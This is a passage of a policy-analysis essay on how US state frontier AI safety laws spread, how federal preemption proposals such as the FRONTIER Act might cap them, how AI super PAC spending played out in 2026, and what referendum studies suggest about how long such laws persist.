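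Illinois legislators have made a similar argument, estimating that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The exact share probably matters less for frontier rules than for cars, because a developer can show the same framework to the whole country for free, while a carmaker has to fit extra equipment to every vehicle it sells under the stricter standard.

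An AI safety law in one state may reduce the pressure for a law in another, which Shipan and Volden argued a smoking law cannot do. A smoking ban in Illinois does not clear the air in an Indiana restaurant. But if California's law makes a developer test its models more carefully, people in Indiana benefit too, and their legislators have less reason to act. A fourth law with the same text would mainly give Indiana its own incident reports and the power to impose its own penalties. When companies apply one state's rules everywhere, this could therefore slow the spread of statutes, even though it makes each new statute cheaper to comply with.

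Legislators can also wait for a higher level of government to act. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarises later research by Shipan, Volden and a colleague on how congressional debate affects state laws. In states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, a state law became less likely when Congress merely discussed a problem, perhaps because legislators hoped Congress would deal with it.

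### California's data-breach law

California has set a national pattern for technology companies before. In 2002, it became the first state to require businesses to tell residents when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data. By 2018, when South Dakota and Alabama passed their versions, every state had such a law.

The law spread slowly at first, then faster after a scandal. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained people's personal records. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, the only people it was legally required to tell. After attorneys general in other states protested, it notified about 110,000 more people across the country. Many states passed breach notification laws within the next two years.

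The scandal's influence on laws elsewhere is hard to separate from that of the Californian law. California's duty to notify made public a theft that ChoicePoint might otherwise have kept quiet, and legislators elsewhere then used the incident to argue for laws of their own.

SB 53 is less likely to work this way, because developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary, but it will combine and anonymize the details. Legislators in other states could learn from the summary that incidents are common, but they would not learn which companies were involved or face 110,000 angry constituents.

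The breach laws also show that a law can spread without becoming uniform. States copied the basic duty to send notices but disagreed about which data it covered, how quickly companies had to act, and whether they also had to tell the attorney general. Businesses asked Congress for a single national rule for years, but Congress never passed a general one. If frontier AI laws follow the same path, developers could face many small differences in the rules long after the main idea is uncontroversial.

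### From SB 1047 to the auditing laws

California's SB 1047 may have been the first frontier AI bill to influence other states, even though it never became law. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. Nine months later, New York's legislature nevertheless passed the original RAISE Act, which had several of the same features. It shared SB 1047's test for computing costs and would also have banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

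In California, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around it. After Newsom signed SB 53, Hochul could point to it as a milder model, and New York rewrote RAISE to match most of it.

Illinois moved much faster. Sponsors announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 about a week later. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that legislators had modelled it on the Californian and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a de facto national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. The bill's main addition is a yearly outside audit, which legislators in California and New York had dropped from their own laws.

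California took up AI auditing again on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. SB 813 lets California officially recognise independent verification organisations that meet its criteria. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires developers to obtain an audit. Nine days later, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

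California legislators introduced both of the state's bills in February 2025, more than a year before the Illinois bill appeared, so the dates do not support the idea that California was catching up with Illinois here.

Other states have considered frontier bills without passing them. A Republican legislator in Michigan introduced one in June 2025 that included yearly audits. In 2026, a Utah Republican proposed that frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. Massachusetts lawmakers wanted the strictest state safeguards in the country, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in late October 2026, still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier laws.

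Three states in 13 months is a small share of state activity on AI. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026 and found growing attention to child safety, data centres and consumer protection. But California's data breach law also had few followers in its first two years.

Members of Congress have also taken up the approach. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes it as a national version of the states' approach to frontier models, though it would also override some state laws for three years. This resembles the California Effect that Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested, but the bill is still only a discussion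 draft.

### Did a mild first law lead to stricter ones?

Supporters of SB 53 could hope that a modest law would make stronger ones easier to pass. Legislators can add to a text that companies already accept, and officials gain experience applying it. A law can also create its own supporters. Once auditing firms earn money from Illinois's audit requirement, they will have a reason to ask other states for the same rule, and developers that already pay for audits may want their competitors to pay for them too.

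Several later changes fit this account. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines for incident reports, New York gave a new office the power to write rules, Illinois added audits, and California began to regulate auditors. Jon Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by Shaw Local, called such requirements "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability".

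New York legislators rewrote the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, removing its ban on risky releases and cutting its maximum penalties. Illinois then adopted the lower penalties.

Companies can also cite the existing laws to argue against stricter ones, because any difference reduces uniformity. Jeremy Kudon, head of the start-up coalition American Innovators Network, told Illinois legislators that the audit requirement broke with the common standard. He also called it too expensive for start-ups, although the revenue test exempts all but the largest developers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing bills partly because they could add to regulatory fragmentation, Xinhua reports. OpenAI supported both California bills but warned of confusion in Massachusetts.

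How much SB 53 weakened New York's law depends on what Hochul would have done without it. If she would have signed the original RAISE Act, New York ended up with a much weaker law because of SB 53. If she would have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 saved the bill by giving her an acceptable alternative. Her objection to "broad compliance obligations" makes a veto plausible, but she could also have negotiated changes without a Californian text to copy.

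So far, states have tightened the rules on reporting and checking but have not restricted developers' choice of whether to release a model. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom's expert panel recommended in November 2026 would change that. Until a legislature adopts a similar power, SB 53 seems more likely to lead to modest additions than to a return to SB 1047.

### What else could explain the sequence

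Similarity between two laws does not prove that one influenced the other. Gilardi (2016), a political scientist, distinguishes convergence, in which governments' policies become more alike, from diffusion, which concerns the process behind the change. Frontier AI laws could have converged for at least three reasons besides one state influencing another.

The Secure AI Project, a non-profit, was one of the outside groups that sponsored California's SB 53, and its policy director later testified for the Illinois bill. If Illinois legislators listened because California had already passed a version, the law spread through the group. But the group might have taken the same proposal to Illinois whatever happened in California, in which case SB 53's passage made no difference there. Shipan and Volden's finding on cigarette sales suggests that strong advocates can make earlier laws more influential,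 so the group's involvement in both states does not rule out California's influence on Illinois.

Companies also lobbied for uniformity, which may help explain why Illinois copied California. Companies can only ask for consistency with a law that exists, so their lobbying was itself an effect of SB 53 if that law was why they wanted matching rules. It was a separate cause if they mainly hoped to influence Congress, or if they supported a familiar text because they feared that Illinois would otherwise write something worse.

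Finally, AI systems became more alarming during 2026. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, mentioned an attack on a municipal water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon for public release. The better-known attack on Hugging Face took place in July, after the Illinois bill had passed, so it cannot explain that vote, but it could have helped California's auditing bills in September. La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial* reports that the state government cited recent incidents as a reason for controls. Those bills dated from early 2025, so the incidents may explain why they became law but not why they were proposed.

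The New York case comes closest to a controlled comparison. The same legislature, sponsors and governor dealt with the same bill before and after California enacted SB 53, and the bill's text became more like SB 53. This is strong evidence that California's law influenced the content of New York's, but it does not show that any state passed a frontier law because another had.

To test whether SB 53 itself influenced other states, researchers would need to compare states within the same year, so that legislators in all of them had read about the same incidents. They would also need to record where each advocacy group and developer lobbied, and how hard. If SB 53 did have an influence, states with close ties to California or similar politics should be more likely to act after it passed than other states with equally active lobbyists. If alarm about AI was the main cause, bills should have multiplied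 everywhere at about the same time, with much more varied contents.

Three enacted laws are far too few for such a study. Shipan and Volden used about a hundred adoptions of smoking restrictions. Researchers could instead study bills, which are much more numerous, and compare what the same group proposed before and after Newsom signed SB 53. If the group's bills adopted California's revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk only after that date, the signing probably influenced their wording. If the group was already using that wording, its bills and SB 53 may have had the same drafters. Michigan could provide a second case like New York's, because its bill was also older than SB 53. A later switch to California's definitions would suggest that the signed law had shaped the text there too.

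## How a law can make later laws less likely

A frontier AI law can make it harder to pass the laws its supporters hoped would follow. State laws can prompt Congress to pass a weaker national law that displaces them. A bill can bring its opponents together, and they may stay organised after the vote to fight the next bill. A weak law can persuade voters and legislators that they have dealt with a problem, so few of them push for a stronger law.

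### How Congress displaced California's spam law

Congress can choose how much state law to displace. A federal floor lets states pass stricter rules, while a federal ceiling prohibits them, even if the federal rules are weak.

In September 2003, Governor Gray Davis of California signed SB 186, a strict law against unwanted commercial email that was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. On 16 December, President George W. Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act, which limited how strictly states could regulate such email. It took effect on the same day as the Californian law and overrode that law's main ban before anyone could enforce it.

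| | California's SB 186 | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited advertising by email | Illegal without consent or an existing business relationship | Legal until the recipient opts out |
| Who can sue | Recipients, email providers and the attorney general | Federal and state officials and internet providers, but not ordinary recipients |
| Stricter state rules | Not applicable | Displaced, except rules against false or deceptive messages |

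The federal law let a company send advertising to every address it had, as long as it stopped writing to people who objected. That rule remains in force more than twenty years later. Californians can still sue over misleading subject lines because Congress left state rules on deception in place.

The federal effort began before California's law. Senators Conrad Burns and Ron Wyden introduced a bill in 2000, and more than 30 states had spam laws by 2003. But the Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act 97 to 0 about a month after Davis signed SB 186, and advertisers had an obvious reason to want it in force by January. California's law probably had more effect on the timing of the federal act than on whether Congress passed one.

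### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze

The federal contest over state AI laws began with a much broader proposal. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, with no federal safety rules in exchange. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) credits Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, with forcing a vote on it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

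Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language by November. Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published a letter urging congressional leaders to keep a moratorium out of the annual defence bill, and the second attempt also failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws they considered "onerous".

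An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a further attempt by the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026, the commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over the Colorado act, which the state rewrote before any court ruled.

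The White House had a more direct effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a frontier bill, HB 286, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. A House committee approved it without a dissenting vote. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and that the bill died in the Senate. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it.

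The letter stopped or delayed a law without any change in federal law. Fiefia's political career continued, and in June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. A Republican White House probably has the most influence over Republican legislatures like Utah's. Illinois passed its frontier law five months after the executive order, and Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the trade group CCIA, according to Broadband Breakfast.

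On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

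That clause could have displaced all three state frontier laws, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out. It would also have affected other laws, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named California's law on training-data summaries and parts of its law on marking AI-generated content.

The freeze and the new transparency and audit duties would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia considered even that too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". States could not have adjusted their laws on AI development during that time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years.

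Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling (quoted in Roll Call, 2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. The opposition was bipartisan, as 98 of them were Republicans (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

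### The FRONTIER Act and Section 9(b)

Obernolte and Trahan then split up the package and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The act divides developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
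| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation of whether the safeguards are adequate |

In several ways, the bill is stricter than any of the state laws. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own standards, but under the bill federal officials would set minimum standards. The Illinois audit covers only whether a developer follows the rules and its own framework, while the bill would have outside assessors also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough. Most of the bill's penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

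Rep. Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding based on current facts.

Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of statutes the clause is meant to cover, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. States would keep general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children and rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could choose to help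 enforce the federal law.

The CAN-SPAM Act replaced California's spam ban with a much weaker law, whereas the FRONTIER Act would replace three state laws with a stronger national one. States would mainly lose the chance to pass stricter laws later. California could not, for example, adopt the 48-hour deadline for incident reports that Newsom's expert panel recommended in November. The panel's proposed power to shut down dangerous AI systems does not fit neatly into any of the three areas in Section 9(b), so courts might have to decide whether California could still create it.

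A ceiling would also worsen a weakness in the bill. According to the summary, the official in charge could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the federal duties would not apply to those models. A state that tried to cover them could face a lawsuit over whether Section 9(b) allowed it to.

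### The November proposal for a floor

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would change Section 9(b) so that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

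A federal floor would not necessarily save the existing state laws. A stricter federal duty would replace the state's version. The comparison is harder when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report an incident and the federal law gives them 72, but the state defines incidents more narrowly. A court that compared only the deadlines would keep the state's, while one that compared the reporting rules as a whole might not. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so nobody outside the negotiations knows how the bill would settle this.

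The floor isn't close to becoming law either. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Their majorities are also too small to override a Trump veto without substantial Republican support. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

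| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws on most subjects | 10 years | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build AI models | 3 years unless renewed | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No limit in the sponsor's summary | In a House committee |
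| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only state rules weaker than the federal ones | Not yet known | Full text unpublished |

### When is a first law worth the risk of a ceiling?

A first state law can make other states more likely to act and also make a federal ceiling more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten states each have a 20% chance of passing a frontier law, and that there is a 10% chance of a ceiling that voids all of them. The expected number of state laws left standing is:

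E = n × p × (1 − q)

Here n is the number of states, p is each state's chance of passing a law and q is the chance of a ceiling. The result is 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.8 laws.

If a first law elsewhere raised each state's chance to 25% and the chance of a ceiling stayed at 10%, the expected number would rise from 1.8 to 2.25. If the first law also made a ceiling more likely, the gain would shrink. It would disappear if the chance of a ceiling reached 28%, almost triple the original 10%, because 2.5 × (1 − 0.28) = 1.8.

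The formula assumes that the chance of a ceiling is independent of how many of the ten states pass laws. That is probably too optimistic, because companies have more reason to lobby Congress when they face eight state laws than when they face one. A ceiling would then tend to be more likely when there were more state laws for it to void.

Suppose instead that the chance of a ceiling starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points with every law that passes. If K states pass laws, an average of K × (1 − K/10) survive. Assuming that the states decide independently of one another, averaging over all the possible values of K gives:

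E = 9 × p × (1 − p)

| Each state's chance of passing a law | Laws left standing, ceiling fixed at 10% | Laws left standing, ceiling more likely with each law |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 6.75 | 1.69 |

A first law that raises the states' chances from 20% to 25% still helps, but it adds only about a quarter of a law on average, instead of nearly half. Once each state's chance passes 50%, the growing risk of a ceiling outweighs the additional laws.

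In both versions, a ceiling counts as a pure loss, which was nearly true of California's spam ban. But suppose the federal law imposing the ceiling were worth as much as three state laws. With a 20% chance for each state and a 10% chance of a ceiling, the expected value would be 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1 state laws. With the first law and a 28% chance of a ceiling, it would rise to 1.8 + 0.84 = 2.64. Supporters of regulation would then have no reason to fear provoking Congress. How worried they should be therefore depends as much on the quality of the federal law as on its probability.

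### Would the preemption drive have come anyway?

The three frontier laws cannot have started the drive for preemption. House Republicans proposed the moratorium in May 2025, before New York's legislature passed RAISE and before Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The moratorium covered AI laws on almost every subject, and few of the 1,134 AI bills that states considered in 2025 concerned frontier models. The administration's first prominent lawsuit was over Colorado's law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems.

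State AI legislation clearly caused the drive for federal preemption, since without it there would have been nothing to preempt. The frontier laws then strengthened a campaign that was already under way. Albergotti heard in September 2025 that the White House saw SB 53 as "another reason" for a federal block. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says it was "probably not a coincidence" that the June 2026 draft appeared shortly after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. Representative Scott Peters supported both the draft and the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes him praising the act for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork".

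Congress had another reason to take up frontier AI in 2026. Bullock says the debate changed markedly in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Until then, the administration had mostly dismissed AI's risks to national security. Members of Congress might therefore have drafted a frontier safety bill that summer even if no state had passed one, and companies would probably have asked for it to include preemption.

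The state laws' influence is clearer in the federal bill's content. The FRONTIER Act has the same compute threshold as SB 53, a similar requirement to publish a safety framework, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Section 9(b) displaces state rules in exactly the areas those laws cover. Without the state laws, Congress might have displaced state rules in different areas or paired the displacement with weaker duties.

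Most of the pressure for preemption would probably have existed without the frontier laws. In the example with a fixed ceiling, the first law does net harm only if it raises the chance of a ceiling by more than 18 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to attribute to SB 53, because Congress had already voted on a much broader ban before Newsom signed the bill. The main House proposal has since moved from a ceiling towards a floor, although the elections explain that better than any state law does.

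### Opponents who stay organised

Some opponents of SB 1047 continued to oppose state AI laws after the bill failed in September 2024. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against the bill. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have since given $25 million each to Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light federal rules that override state laws. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

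Leading the Future began in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed RAISE. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) places it among committees modelled on Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024. These committees raise very large funds, spend heavily against candidates who favour regulation and give money to allies in both parties. Lawmakers who see a colleague lose may then avoid the subject.

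The main target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

The result is poor evidence that voters punished Bores for RAISE, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. It also does not show that money decided the race, since Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. But a state legislator thinking about running for Congress might still draw those conclusions. The race showed that sponsoring a frontier law can attract $8 million in hostile spending and even more in support.

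The two networks spent similar amounts over the whole campaign, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

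Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI committees had gone to contested general election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two committees, to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost.

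White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called where crypto and AI committees had spent money. These results don't show clearly whether spending against AI regulation works, because most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, some came from groups that want stricter AI rules, and Republicans lost heavily that night for many reasons.

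### Did the money deter legislators?

Legislators kept passing and proposing AI laws after Bores lost. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, the FRONTIER Act appeared the same month, and California enacted its auditing laws in September. Saxena reports that 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker that month to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First. So did Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law.

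Some candidates Leading the Future helped did not adopt its position. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

The network also lost donors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Stan reports that the network had just over $20 million left after the elections. It plans to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

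In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's money, in comments NDTV Profit republished from a news agency. He has an interest in saying so, but the laws passed that summer support his prediction.

Deterrence may still have occurred in ways that are hard to observe. A legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record of the decision, and one who quietly weakens a bill can give other reasons. Industry funders also need to win over fewer people to block a law than supporters need to pass one. A federal bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a few sympathetic senators or committee chairs may be enough to stop it. Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing state legislators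 who plan to run for Congress with those who do not. If only the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026, the spending against Bores would be a likely cause.

Opposition can also provoke organised support. Public First began a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and Bores's defeat mobilised more advocates of AI safety. In June, workers and activists who wanted stronger rules launched another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. A legislator who sponsors a frontier bill in 2027 will therefore have better-funded opponents and allies than Wiener had in 2024.

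### When a weak law satisfies demand

A mild law can delay a stricter one even if opposition to the stricter one hasn't grown. Voters hear that the state has regulated AI and turn to other problems. Legislators who voted for the law can claim credit for it, so they gain less by voting for another. Companies can ask legislators to wait and see how the existing law works, which is reasonable in the first year, but they can still use the same argument in the fifth to put off stricter rules.

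The first federal law on cigarette warnings blocked stronger rules for a few years. In 1964, after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring strong warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress replaced it the next year with a law that required only a mild caution on packs. That law also stopped the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. As that date approached, the commission proposed tougher rules again. In 1970, Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

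The tobacco industry thus gained about five years. It is unclear from this case how much of the delay came from the first law satisfying demand for regulation, because Congress had also banned stronger advertising rules during that time. The case does suggest that an expiry date matters. Congress had to decide again in 1969, but the CAN-SPAM Act's ceiling has no end date, and Congress has never returned to the stricter Californian approach. The three-year limit in the June 2026 draft would also have forced a new decision on AI.

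There is little sign so far that SB 53 satisfied demand for AI regulation in California. Within 14 months of signing it, Newsom had approved the auditing laws and published his panel's much stricter recommendations. But 2026 was unusual because AI agents broke into companies and governments. In a quieter year, legislators might have waited for the first yearly summary of incidents, due in 2027.

A weak law can only block a stronger one that had a real chance of passing. SB 1047 had already failed when Wiener introduced SB 53, so the milder law did not block a stricter one in California in 2025. The risk is greater where legislators have the votes for a strong bill and accept a weak one to save time or avoid a fight.

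## Whether early rules last

The longer a frontier AI law lasts, the longer its side effects continue. The US cigarette-warning law of 1965 held back stronger rules for about five years. Other early rules have lasted for decades, and some disappeared before anyone had to obey them.

A policy's persistence is the extent to which passing it now changes whether it is in force years later. A law can stay in force for a century and still have low persistence if legislators would otherwise have passed it a year later.

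### Close referendums in US states

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, measured policy persistence directly, using more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900. The economics blog Marginal Revolution published the abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023), when he was presenting the study to possible employers.

Popular policies are more likely to pass and more likely to survive, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect of passing. Freitas-Groff avoided this by using regression discontinuity, which here means comparing proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. Proposals with 50.1% and 49.9% of the vote are about equally popular, but only the first becomes law, and rain on polling day could have reversed the results. If narrow winners and narrow losers then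 have very different histories, the vote itself is the likely cause.

He used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50%, and traced whether each policy or a version of it was in force in later years. In simplified form, the effect of passing is:

Effect after t years = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force

A century after the vote, just under 80% of proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades, after which the gap between the two groups almost stopped narrowing. Passing was estimated to raise a proposal's chance of being in force by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

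Adding up the gap year by year gives the average time that passing a policy adds. A gap that never falls below 40 points adds at least 40 years over the first century. Freitas-Groff thinks the total is probably at least 100 years because the gap was closing so slowly by the end, but that estimate requires projecting beyond his data. The hundred-year figure also depends on the oldest part of the data, since only policies put to a vote by the early 1920s are old enough. Groups that fund policy campaigns had typically assumed that passing a policy adds about five years.

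To test whether old laws survive because they do nothing, Freitas-Groff rated how much each policy mattered and used official forecasts of its effect on the state budget. Neither measure was clearly related to persistence.

Fading attention best explained his data. A policy reaches the ballot when unusually many people care about it. Interest then returns to normal, and neither side finds it worthwhile to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds once a policy took effect, or that having a policy in place built support for it.

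This explanation makes the result less applicable to AI. Persistence was somewhat lower for policies that had attracted a lot of interest before the vote or were likely to attract more afterwards. Attention to AI has grown since Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, so the law's supporters and opponents both have more reason to revisit it.

A failed proposal is also more likely to pass later when legislators can adjust how strict it is. In Freitas-Groff's smaller sample from Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. The path from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits this pattern closely.

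SB 53 also passed comfortably. A law with broad support is more likely to pass at a second attempt if it fails the first time, so the first success matters less. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, which would reduce a 40-point effect to about 30 points.

### What happens after a narrow defeat

Town referendums on protecting land show how quickly a failed proposal can return. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used regression discontinuity to study 1,640 of these votes in 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Most of the proposals were for a bond or a tax to buy or preserve open space.

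| After a narrow failure, compared with a narrow success | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Additional referendums held | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Additional referendums passed | 0.1 | 0.28 |

Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the towns tried again after a defeat and over a quarter eventually succeeded. These figures are differences in the average number of referendums, so they only roughly match the share of towns that tried again. A town that won its first vote could also hold another to buy more land.

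The method depends on narrow winners and losers being alike in other ways, and the two groups of towns did have similar incomes, education levels and recent construction. An unusual number of votes just above the threshold could have meant that someone had manipulated the results, but the researchers found no sign of this. A conventional comparison of all winning and losing towns gave estimates that differed by a factor of about ten, so such comparisons can be very misleading.

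Towns that lost a vote did not fully catch up. Most had still not passed a measure after five years. Those that tried again tended to ask for less money per resident than towns that returned after winning, though this difference was weaker among close votes.

A failed frontier AI bill is probably more likely to be proposed again than a failed proposal for a town to buy land. The town's campaign may depend on a few volunteers and one farm that is for sale, whereas the groups behind frontier bills have paid staff and can take the same text to another state.

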